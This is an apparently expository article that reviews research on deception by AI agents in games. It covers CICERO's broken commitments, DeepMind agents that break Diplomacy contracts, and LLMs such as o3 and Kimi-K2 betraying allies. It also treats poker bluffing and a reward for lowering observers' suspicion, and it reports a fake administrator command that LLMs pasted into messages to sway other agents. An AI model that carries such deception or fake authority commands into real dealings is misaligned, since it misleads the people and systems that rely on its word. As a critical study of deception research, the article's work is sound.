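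FinTech Weekly reported that when the press covered Park and colleagues' findings, a Meta spokesperson described CICERO as purely a research project, with models "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy". A handful of examples from 40 games can't show how often CICERO misled people, or whether it misled them more than they misled each other.

### Twenty-four games with people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues set out to measure how much CICERO deceived people. Co-author Jonathan May calls this "an important and difficult question" in *Deception, Persuasion and AI*, an account of the work from the Information Sciences Institute, one of the institutions behind it. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Each of the 24 games had two to four humans, with copies of CICERO playing the other countries. A game usually lasted 14 movement turns,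 with ten minutes of negotiation in each.

Unlike the people in Meta's league, these players knew they would face a program. Before each negotiation, they entered their planned moves. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were bots. The average F-score of these guesses, which is high only if players spot most of the bots and rarely accuse a human, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end.

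CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. For each of the seven countries, CICERO's copies also finished with more supply centres on average than the humans who played that country. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

### Broken commitments

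To find broken commitments, the researchers turned chat into moves that a program could compare with the final orders. Annotators labelled 8,878 utterances with abstract meaning representation, a notation for who does what to whom in a sentence. The researchers trained a parser on these labels and ran it on the messages. They counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient submitted a move that the sender had suggested and the recipient hadn't originally planned.

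| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.57%) | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

By this count, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often per message as CICERO broke commitments to people. But CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with about 107 for a human, so each copy of CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each human about 1.4. It would be better to divide by the number of commitments each side made, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't give that number.

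The counts are also noisy. In a sample of 4,792 messages, the detector flagged 39 as broken commitments, and experts agreed with 20 of them, a precision of 0.51. It missed 8 of the 28 that the experts found, a recall of 0.71. If these error rates applied equally to everyone, CICERO would have broken about 38 commitments to humans, humans would have broken about 25 to each other, and the ratio between the rates would stay the same. But the researchers don't report separate error rates for people and CICERO. They mention that the parser sometimes wrongly extracts a move from a short reply such as "Sure". If people write such replies more often than CICERO does, the detector overstates how often people break commitments.

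The detector also misses some kinds of deception entirely. It recognises commitments to particular moves but not to alliances, and it looks back only one message, while real deals often take a long exchange. It can also misread conditional promises. In one case, Italy promised to retreat if it lost Serbia, and the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia. The detector might well have missed or misread CICERO's promise to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and it would have missed CICERO's claim about a girlfriend because that claim didn't concern a move.

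Human players also changed their minds. One, playing France, agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved there. Meta's defence of CICERO would also apply to this player.

### Who lied, and who suspected it

The human players marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to CICERO and 45 to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages that humans sent. A fairer comparison is the share of messages to each kind of recipient that were lies, which was about 5.3% for CICERO and 2.0% for humans. The researchers think that people lied more to CICERO because they believed it didn't hold grudges. That belief was roughly correct, since CICERO doesn't model lasting trust. If the researchers are right, the clearest case in these games of players lying based on their beliefs about the target's mind is humans lying to CICERO.

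There is no matching count of CICERO's lies because nobody could mark its messages in the same way. People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO as suspected lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. In 45% of survey responses, people agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and in 17% they agreed that the AI players had.

These suspicions were unreliable. Recipients caught 5 of the 45 lies that people told each other. In a sample from four games, players marked 289 messages they received as lies, and experts agreed that 5 of them were lies. However, the experts identified only 3 of 75 messages that the senders had marked as lies, probably because a lie about an alliance or a third player doesn't show up in the orders.

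People suspected CICERO about twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer commitments per message. One likely reason is that they knew a bot was playing and became good at spotting it. Epistemic vigilance includes checking who is speaking, and players may discount what they know a program wrote. This may also explain part of the gap in persuasion. Humans and CICERO both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but humans persuaded other humans 21.1% of the time, while CICERO persuaded them 10.9% of the time. CICERO may have chosen its suggestions badly, or people may have refused because a bot was asking. It might have been more persuasive in the league, where nobody knew a bot was playing.

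The persuasion figures are fairly reliable, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. They are also the study's closest measure of a message's effect on its target, because they compare the target's plans before and after the conversation. But they cover honest advice as well as deception, and a change of plan doesn't show which belief changed. Wongkamjan and colleagues left measuring changes in belief to future work.

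### How much the talking mattered

If deception contributed much to CICERO's wins, it should do worse without language. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games that CICERO played against itself, with three of the seven copies able to send messages and the other four silent. In 60 games, the three talkers used CICERO's ordinary English. In another 60, their messages conveyed only the content about game actions. In the remaining 60, they sent random messages from old Diplomacy games, which had little connection to the position.

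The researchers then estimated how many supply centres each condition added, controlling for which country a copy was playing. The best condition, which passed on only game actions, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. No form of communication differed significantly from random messages.

This seems to conflict with Meta's own test, in which a copy of CICERO without dialogue scored clearly less than an equal share against six ordinary copies. Differences in set-up could explain this. Meta's silent copy faced six opponents who could all coordinate with one another, while each talker in the later test had only two others to talk to. That copy also ignored dialogue in its planning. Talking may help CICERO most when many others are talking, but neither test shows whether the benefit comes from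 coordination or deception.

Neither test included human players. Copies of CICERO interpret messages using the same models that CICERO uses to write them, so they can't stand in for wary humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 more games in which CICERO would play humans but could send only messages about moves, to see whether it still won as often.

Even that experiment would test CICERO's language without changing its estimate of what other players expect. To link its deception to belief tracking, a researcher would have to ask people what they expected CICERO to do, compare their answers with the policy it computes for itself in each pairwise simulation, and see whether its broken commitments helped it more when that policy matched their expectations. The 24 games came close to supplying the data because players marked which messages they believed, but Wongkamjan and colleagues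 don't report how many of CICERO's 53 broken commitments to humans were in messages marked as believed.

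## Diplomacy agents that agree to a plan and break it

CICERO negotiated in ordinary English, so people can argue about what it promised and whether it meant it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by having its agents, built mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, sign formal contracts instead. Some of them follow a written rule for breaking those contracts, and the rule shows exactly what an agent assumes about the partner it betrays.

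The agents began as programs that played Diplomacy without communicating. Like CICERO, each has a policy network and a value network. The value network here estimates each player's chance of winning. Both networks had learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Kramár and colleagues kept the networks fixed and added procedures for negotiating.

### Contracts

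A contract lists the orders that each of two players may give on the next turn. In Mutual Proposal, the first of two negotiation protocols, the only possible contract is peace, which bars each player from entering the other's provinces or supply centres or helping anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract and compares its chances of winning.

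Under the second protocol, Propose-Choose, a contract fixes every order that both players will give. Each player offers one contract to every other player, then picks one from all those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same one, so an agent has to offer terms that the other side will want. It ranks contracts by the Nash bargaining score, a measure from game theory:

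(d₁ − d₁⁰) · (d₂ − d₂⁰)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two players' chances of winning under the contract, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it, allowing for deals they could make with others. The score favours balanced deals. A contract that adds 0.03 to each player's chances scores 0.0009, while one that adds 0.05 to one and 0.01 to the other scores 0.0005. The score includes the other player's gain but no estimate of what that player believes.

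When the rules forced agents to keep their contracts, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal.

### The deviator's one assumption

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. Their Baseline Negotiator always keeps its contracts. The Simple Deviator negotiates in the same way but then chooses its orders as if it had never made a deal. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the agreement, and compares its best orders overall with its best orders among those that respect its contracts. If the best orders overall have a higher estimated value, it breaks the contract.

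Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and Germany has one in Munich. They agree that France will move to Marseilles and Germany to Silesia. The table gives invented values for France's chance of winning.

| France's order | Germany goes to Silesia, as agreed | Germany stays in Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Marseilles, as agreed | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Munich | 0.30 | 0.10 |

France can take Munich if Germany leaves, but its attack fails for lack of support if Germany stays. Suppose that, without a contract, Germany would stay 70% of the time. Attacking would then be worth 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.16 to France and going to Marseilles 0.172, so France would go to Marseilles. Once there is a contract, the Conditional Deviator assumes that Germany will go to Silesia, which makes attacking worth 0.30 and going to Marseilles 0.20, so it attacks. The Simple Deviator still uses the 70% figure, so it goes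 to Marseilles and keeps the contract by accident.

The Conditional Deviator's assumption is a crude form of action prediction. It restricts Germany's policy to the orders that the contract allows, without estimating why Germany would obey or what Germany expects France to do. It also ignores Germany's past conduct, so if Germany has broken its last three contracts with France, the Conditional Deviator still assumes that Germany will keep a fourth. When two Conditional Deviators make a deal, each assumes the other will keep it. In the example, if Germany also breaks the contract and stays in Munich, France's attack fails and France ends up with 0.10, instead of the 0.16 it would have had by going to Marseilles.

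The victim has something like a false belief. Under a peace contract, a Baseline Negotiator chooses its moves by simulating a partner that keeps the peace, and the deviator gains because that forecast is wrong. If the forecast counts as a belief, the Conditional Deviator deceives its partner without representing that belief.

Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each mixture of deviators and Baseline Negotiators, which keep their agreements. Simple Deviators clearly won more often than Baseline Negotiators, even though they made no use of their partners' promises. This was probably because their partners had given up some options and they had not. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. The two deviators negotiate identically and use the same networks, so the main difference between them is that Conditional Deviators forecast the partner's move.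 Comparing them is close to testing whether adding a model to an agent makes it deceive better, except that the added model predicts actions, not beliefs.

### Agents that punish

Kramár and colleagues next built two kinds of agent that react when a partner breaks a contract. Binary Negotiators make no more deals with the offender for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the offender lose. They choose orders that maximise

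Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's, and α, which sets how much the agent cares about punishment, is 1. Suppose Germany can choose between orders that give it a 0.12 chance and France 0.25, and orders that give it 0.10 and France 0.15. It normally prefers the first. After a betrayal it compares −0.13 with −0.05 and chooses the second, giving up 0.02 of its own chances to take 0.10 from France.

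Binary Negotiators sharply reduced the deviators' advantage. When Sanctioning Agents were the majority, Conditional Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. The Conditional Deviator can't adjust to punishment because its value network was trained on games without contracts. The 0.30 it assigns to taking Munich doesn't include the effect of retaliation for the broken promise, so it keeps breaking contracts for small gains and gets punished early in the game.

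To find out whether a deviator could do better by choosing its moment, Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator. It keeps every contract until the first turn on which breaking one would gain enough and the victim could do little about it, and from then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator. It measures the gain, φ, as the difference between its best orders overall and its best honest orders, which is 0.10 in the example. It measures the danger by

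ψ = min(Vⱼ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

where j is the strongest partner it has a contract with, and both chances are those after the betrayal. If France would have 0.30 and Germany 0.10, ψ is 0.10. The second term covers the case in which the partner is the only serious rival left. If France would have 0.50 and Germany 0.45, ψ is only 0.05, because Germany would be trying to stop France in any case and France has little more to lose by angering it.

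The researchers tried a grid of thresholds for φ and ψ against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the settings that won most often. The resulting agent, the Learned Deviator, honoured 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. In the few games with a betrayal, the betrayal came on average at turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose. The agent won a little over half of those games, but betrayal may not have been the reason, because the agent waited until it had a lot to gain and little to fear.

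Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game had one winner, a 1.7% advantage would mean that it won about 14.5% of games and a Sanctioning Agent won about 14.3%. With a little over 40,000 games in each setting, the standard error of that advantage would be about 1.4%, so the true advantage could be zero.

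Punishment made the agent more honest by changing the payoffs, without requiring it to track suspicion. Neither φ nor ψ represents whether the partner expects a betrayal. There was also no suspicion to track, because a Sanctioning Agent trusts its partner completely until the first breach and never forgives it afterwards. Tracking would be useful against a partner that grew wary before any breach, for instance one that left an army in Munich once France had become strong enough to be tempted to break the agreement. Even this wariness could come from payoffs alone. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) addresses the listener's problem, using a value model from CICERO to flag Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

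Kramár and colleagues observe that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game itself rewards this, so similar behaviour is poor evidence that agents and humans reason alike. They also warn that punishment may not last. Punishing a betrayer puts the punisher at some disadvantage, so agents that went on learning might stop doing it, and betrayal could become worthwhile again.

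### Language models that talk freely

General-purpose language models have since played Diplomacy in free conversation without special training. In June 2025 the media company Every began broadcasting games between models, which Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes as a way to learn whether models keep their word when they compete. According to Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you?*, OpenAI's o3 led a coalition against Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, and then took the win for itself. Anthropic's Claude models kept cooperating even when they needed to deceive to survive. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* reports that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray others even when this guaranteed its defeat. These are highlights from a show, so they can't establish how often a model betrays its allies.

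Alex Duffy, who created the series, and his colleagues measured this in a more controlled way in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025). Each tested model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. They counted broken promises for four models, over eight games each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out France's promises from the negotiations, and another judged from the orders that followed whether France had kept them. The table gives the percentage of promises each model broke.

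| Model playing France | Stay neutral | Defend or not attack | Attack together | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 35 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 | about 44 |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 | about 46 |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 51 |

The totals for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from the kinds of promises they made. Kimi-K2's lead comes partly from the kinds of promises it made. Almost half were to attack together, which every model broke often, compared with only about 5% of Mistral-Small's. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small would each have broken about 48%.

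Duffy and colleagues see an "emergent understanding of strategic cost" in the fact that all four models mostly kept promises of neutrality and broke promises of support. Incompetence could explain much of this pattern. A model that leaves its armies in place keeps its promises of neutrality by default, but it breaks its promises of support even if it meant to keep them, because the judge counts a failure to act as a broken promise. These models often fail to act. Under the standard prompts, 59% of Mistral-Small's orders were to hold a unit in place. Across the tested models, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid.

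The scoring is also fairly noisy. Three GPT-4o judges, set to different levels of randomness, agreed 84% of the time when they assessed the same 50 messages. After correction for chance, this is only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.5), and copies of one model can share the same mistakes. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), which studies a different game, avoids part of this problem by having agents declare what they will do next turn and comparing each declaration with the action. By this measure, 44% of declarations were false when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65% were false when they had it. These figures include bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, so they cover more than betrayal.

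Models that broke more promises showed little sign of doing better. On the benchmark's score, which rewards surviving, holding supply centres and winning early, Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small, which broke more promises than Gemini, scored only 31.1. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) classifies messages by tactics such as building rapport or offering reassurance. In human games, players who used these tactics more gained more supply centres. But the classification describes the sender's style and does not show whether the recipient felt reassured or whether the sender thought so.

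### What the betrayer wrote down

Duffy and colleagues asked models to record their own intentions, but not what they thought their allies expected. After each round of negotiation, every model writes a private summary, which it uses as memory when it chooses its orders. It is instructed to list the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. These entries could distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind, which nobody could do from CICERO's transcripts. However, the judge that scores broken promises receives only the promises and the orders.

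The models also rate their relationship with every other player on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Duffy and colleagues compared the ratings that pairs of players gave each other. Kimi-K2's ratings matched the other player's 60–70% of the time, and it also broke the most promises, so they wonder whether its good calibration helped it to betray. The ratings can't show this, because Kimi-K2's rating of Italy reflects its own attitude to Italy, or perhaps its view of how things stand between them, and not its estimate of how Italy rates Kimi-K2. The ratings of two players openly at war will also match perfectly.

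In one game Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy until it agreed to French demands, then invaded it anyway. In the private note that Duffy and colleagues quote, Kimi-K2 wrote that an army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy, that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's south, and that a fleet could support the move. Italy's trust may have made the attack easier, but the reasoning in the note is only about units and provinces.

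In another game Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire, and Russia then attacked Ankara. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 somehow assesses how strong its opponents are. This is possible, but the two games also differ in the country Kimi-K2 played and the state of the board. A model that simply gives in to threatening messages would also have played Turkey in much the same way.

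A separate experiment did measure a change in the target. One of three models played Turkey, which all the other players considered an enemy, and had one round of negotiation to improve their ratings of it. Mistral-Small played all the others. Turkey's instructions told it to use a particular method, such as reasoned argument, an apology or a lie. In one version, the experimenters gave Turkey a fake administrator command and told it the others would obey. The command worked 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies. It also worked for GPT-4.1-mini, which barely changed anyone's mind by other means and only had to paste the command into a message.

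## Bluffing calculated from what an observer would infer

The Diplomacy agents that broke their contracts needed only a forecast of their partner's next move. Bluffing in poker is harder because the opponent sees the bet before responding and can draw conclusions from it. The bluffer has to account for those conclusions, but can do so with arithmetic, without knowing anything about the particular opponent.

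### The arithmetic of a bluff

Suppose Anna and Ben are in the last betting round of a poker hand, with 100 chips in the pot. Ben has a middling hand. Anna's hand is equally likely to be strong and beat Ben's, or weak and lose to it. She can bet nothing, and the better hand takes the pot. Or she can bet 100, and Ben must either call by putting in 100 of his own or fold and give up the pot. Betting with the weak hand is a bluff, and it makes money only if Ben folds.

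If Ben calls, he loses 100 when Anna is strong and gains 200 (the pot and her bet) when she is bluffing. Calling and folding are therefore worth the same to him if one bet in three is a bluff. In general, with a pot of P and a bet of B, the share of bluffs that leaves the caller indifferent is

B / (P + 2B)

so with a bet of 50 it would be one in four. To reach one in three here, Anna bets with all her strong hands and half her weak ones. The table gives her average winnings per hand for this and two other strategies.

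| Weak hands Anna bluffs with | Ben always calls | Ben always folds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| Half | 75 | 75 |
| All | 50 | 100 |

With the balanced strategy, Anna makes 75 whatever Ben does. If she never bluffs, he can hold her to 50 by folding every time, and if she always bluffs, he can do the same by calling every time. The one-in-three figure comes from the payoffs and the assumption that Ben would notice and punish any other ratio, not from reading Ben.

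It's unclear whether a bluff like this counts as deception. Before the bet Ben gave Anna a one in two chance of being strong, and after it he gives her two in three. If she is bluffing, the bet has moved him away from the truth, and if he folds she takes a pot that his hand would have won. But if Ben knows how often Anna bluffs, his odds are right over many hands, so he is closer to being ignorant than to being wrong. Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Facebook, doesn't think of his program's bluffs as dishonest. He told the BBC, as quoted in ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither shaken nor stirred*, that bluffing "is actually mathematical behaviour" and the way to make the most money. That may be true of the program, but the definition of deception fitted to games depends on the bet's effect on Ben.

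### What poker programs keep track of

Brown's best-known program is Pluribus, which he made with Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. It plays Texas Hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and combines them with up to five shared cards that the dealer reveals in stages. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, worked out how much better the alternatives would have done, and made the better ones more likely. It learned to bluff without being instructed to, because if it bet only with good hands, its copies would learn to fold whenever it bet, and a bet with a bad hand would then make money. Brown gives much the same explanation in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*.

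During a hand, Pluribus tracks the probability that it would have reached the current situation with each hand it might be holding (Facebook AI, 2019). It works out how it would act with every one of those hands, so that its bets don't give away the real one, and then picks an action for the cards it has. The probabilities amount to what an opponent who knew Pluribus's strategy would believe about its cards, like the two in three in Anna's case.

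Pluribus doesn't adjust to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. A player who departs from a balanced strategy to exploit someone's weakness becomes exploitable too, because the opponent may change strategy at any moment, and known methods for learning an opponent's habits need too many hands to compete with people. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the rules favour neither side. No such guarantee covers the six-player games that Pluribus plays, but it still won about 5 chips a hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time (p = 0.021), and the professionals had 12 days to look for weaknesses.

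*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, describes the idealised observer that such programs rely on. (Brown and Bakhtin later worked on CICERO.) In its example, two players each hold one card that only a referee can see. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every card they might hold, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the real card. Both players can apply Bayes' rule to the announcement and the action, so they always agree on how likely each of them is to hold each card. Brown and colleagues call these probabilities, 104 of them with a 52-card deck, together with the public record of play, a public belief state.

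They point out that the ordinary game, in which players do see their cards, is strategically identical to this one if the players' policies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the policies, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Their program, ReBeL, learns how good each public belief state is for each player, and it beat a top professional at two-player Hold'em. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that such a program needs the beliefs about both players as input because a record of the betting alone doesn't determine what a position is worth. For example, calling Anna's bet gains Ben nothing on average if a third of her bets are bluffs, but 50 chips if half are.

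A public belief state includes an estimate of what the opponent thinks you hold, which is in form a second-order belief. But ReBeL calculates that estimate from the players' policies, and would attribute the same belief to an opponent who was new to poker or hadn't been paying attention. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a human opponent doesn't announce a policy, and they describe a way to play without knowing it. CICERO's planner instead used records of how people behave after similar conversations to estimate what a player expected.

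### Paying an agent to lower suspicion

Pluribus works out what an observer would infer so that it can reveal little. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Matthew Aitchison, Lyndon Benke and Penny Sweetser go further and reward agents for pushing the inference in the wrong direction.

In their game, Rescue the General, the players are soldiers on a map who can only move and shoot, not talk. In the main scenario, four are blue, one is red and one is green. The blue soldiers know which direction the general is in, and at least two of them must work together to drag him to the edge of the map. The red soldier wants to kill the general but has to find him first. The green soldier is a lumberjack who scores by cutting down trees. Red can see six tiles away and the others five. Red can also see which team each soldier in view belongs to, while blue and green have to work this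 out from behaviour. Red scores 10 if the general dies, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue rescues him.

During training, a red agent assumes that every observer knows how each role tends to play and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 3 in 8 chance that a soldier is hostile. The soldier then passes a lone player without shooting, which 20% of hostile soldiers and 60% of friendly ones would do. Out of 80 such soldiers, 30 would be hostile and 50 friendly. Six of the hostile ones and 30 of the friendly ones would hold their fire, so the chance that this soldier is hostile falls to 6 in 36, or 1 in 6.

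The agent's bonus for an action a depends on a ratio, ρ:

ρ = π*(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) · P(z)

bonus = −log ρ

The numerator, π*(a), is the probability that a player with the agent's true role would do a. The denominator is the overall probability of a for an observer who is unsure of the agent's role. It is the sum, over every role z, of the probability that a player with that role would do a times P(z), the observer's probability that the agent has that role. So ρ is the factor by which the observer's belief in the true role changes. In the example, ρ is 0.20 / 0.45, or about 0.44, which lowers that belief from 3 in 8 to 1 in 6 and earns the agent a bonus of 0.81. If the soldier instead did something that 80% of hostile and 40% of friendly soldiers do, ρ would be 1.45, the observer's suspicion would rise to 6 in 11, and the agent would lose 0.37.

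A part of the network called the deception module estimates every quantity in the formula from the observer's point of view, including what the observer thinks the agent has seen. In training, the module learned to match its guesses about the others' beliefs to their actual predictions. P(z) was therefore learned from these particular observers, but the way they would update was idealised.

Over each step, the agent's reward is

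r = r_game + α · r_bonus

where r_game is the score from the game, r_bonus adds up the bonuses for the living observers, and α sets how much they count. The module mostly ignores observers who are out of sight, keeping a random tenth of them. An observer who already knows the agent's role barely changes his mind whatever it does, so the agent has little to gain from deceiving him.

The bonus shrinks as the deception becomes more common. If hostile soldiers also held their fire 60% of the time, an observer who knew this would learn nothing from seeing it, ρ would be 1, and the bonus would be zero. The same is true for Ben when he knows how often Anna bluffs. A hostile player can blend in with friendly ones, but can't on average mislead an observer who knows how often hostile players deceive.

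### What the bonus achieved

Aitchison and colleagues trained agents in eight runs, each from a different starting point. Red received the bonus in four of the runs, and nobody received it in the other four. They set α to 0.5, which made the bonus about a quarter of red's reward in early tests. Every agent had a deception module, so the two sets of runs differed only in whether red received a bonus for misleading the others. The researchers then had agents from each run play against opponents from all eight.

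The blue soldiers' role predictions show whether red deceived them. By the end of training, blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red received the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. The researchers calculate that a blue player who knew only its own role and the size of each team would have scored 0.659, and conclude that facing deceptive reds left blue worse off than observing nothing. But the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 runs from about 0.54 to 0.70, so it includes 0.659. It also overlaps with the interval for the runs without the bonus. If the bonus really did push blue below 0.659, blue can't have been the Bayesian observer that the formula assumes, because an observer who knows everyone's policy and updates correctly can't score below 0.659 on average.

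Red's average score rose from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it, but red still lost most games. If every game had ended in an outright win or loss, these scores would correspond to win rates of about 6% and 14%. The improvement is statistically significant, but it appeared only at the end of training, and blue eventually did equally well against both kinds of red. The researchers suggest trying a larger bonus.

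When rewarded only for winning, without the bonus, red never developed a deceptive strategy, although one would have helped it at least slightly. The green player did learn to mislead others without the bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass for green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from shooting it.

These runs are unusually good evidence about cause, because the researchers changed one thing and measured both the observers' beliefs and the score. They don't show that a red agent tracks beliefs while it plays, because the researchers discard the deception module after training and the network that chooses the moves never receives the module's estimates. That network may have learned estimates of its own, or it may have learned only which habits earned the bonus, such as keeping near trees. The measure of blue's beliefs has the same problem,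 because it comes from blue's deception module and not from the part that decides whom to shoot. The researchers also didn't test a simpler bonus for behaving like a lumberjack, which might have worked as well.

### How many levels of belief are worth tracking

Red estimates what blue believes about red, but not what blue believes about red's estimate. Aitchison and colleagues justify stopping there with a 2013 simulation study by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij. In that study, agents with first-order or second-order theory of mind beat opponents with shallower theory of mind, but going deeper brought little further benefit.

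Reasoning more deeply can even hurt, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Ben always plays rock out of habit. If Anna knows this, she plays paper and wins. If she assumes that Ben has predicted her paper and will play scissors, she plays rock and only ties. If she assumes that he has predicted that too and will play paper, she plays scissors and loses. A player does best to reason one step further than the opponent, so knowing how deeply the opponent thinks is more useful than being able to think very deeply.

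An equilibrium strategy avoids the problem because it is safe against opponents who think at any depth. But people don't usually play equilibrium strategies. *Suspicion-Agent* (2023), which has GPT-4 plan its play in games with hidden information, cites research suggesting that people instead follow a "cognitive hierarchy", in which some players reason through more steps than others. Its agent is therefore meant to take the opponent's perspective and consider how its own actions will affect what the opponent does later.

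### Language models at the poker table

Language models play without an equilibrium strategy computed in advance, so they might have more use for reading their opponents. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas Hold'em together in 20 sessions of 100 hands. The sessions varied in whether each player had a file for keeping notes between hands and whether the instructions included advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each combination. Other language models scored what the players had written about their opponents from 0 to 5. Level 3 is a conditional prediction, such as that an opponent who bet earlier but doesn't bet on the turn (the fourth shared card) is probably weak. Level 5 is a view of how the opponent sees the player, such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through".

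Players with a notes file often reached Levels 3 to 5, while those without one stayed at Level 0 in every session. Lin and Hou conclude that persistent memory is both necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind. They also separated simple bluffs from those a player made because its model of an opponent predicted a fold. The table gives the share of hands containing each kind.

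| Notes file | Poker advice | Simple bluff | Bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

The contrast in the last column comes partly from the method. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2,950 snapshots of memory files, and the ten sessions with notes would supply almost that many, at one per player per hand. So players without notes seem to have left nothing to score, whatever they were thinking. Lin and Hou answer that these players saw the same information about the game in their context and still formed no opponent models, but reading notes can't reveal a model that nobody wrote down. They concede that one group had permission to write files while the other had orders not to, and they propose a test in which players reflect on their opponents without keeping the results. Their claim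 that the opponent models arose unprompted is also doubtful, since the players without poker advice had instructions to track their opponents.

There is no good evidence that memory made the players better at bluffing. Simple bluffs were more common with notes when the players had poker advice, and less common when they didn't. Lin and Hou don't report how often bluffs of either kind made everyone fold. The gap between the richest and poorest player was about twice as large with notes and advice as with advice alone (45,246 chips against 22,535), but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). Even a significant difference wouldn't show better bluffing, because everyone at a table had notes or nobody did. A fairer test would seat players with notes against players without them.

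In one successful bluff, a player who had noted that an opponent named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn" raised in three successive rounds with a nine and a six, and Doyle folded. The note describes Doyle's behavior, not his beliefs, so the bluff relied on predicting his actions. Most of what Lin and Hou call deception grounded in theory of mind needs only this kind of prediction. Only Level 5 notes describe what an opponent believes about the player, and Lin and Hou don't report whether bluffs based on them worked better.

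The notes also weren't very accurate. Of the 56 labels players gave their opponents, 55% described the direction of the opponent's habits correctly, which is no better than chance. However, stronger labels tended to go with more unusual play (a correlation of 0.36). The players' habits may have differed little, since all the players were copies of one model.

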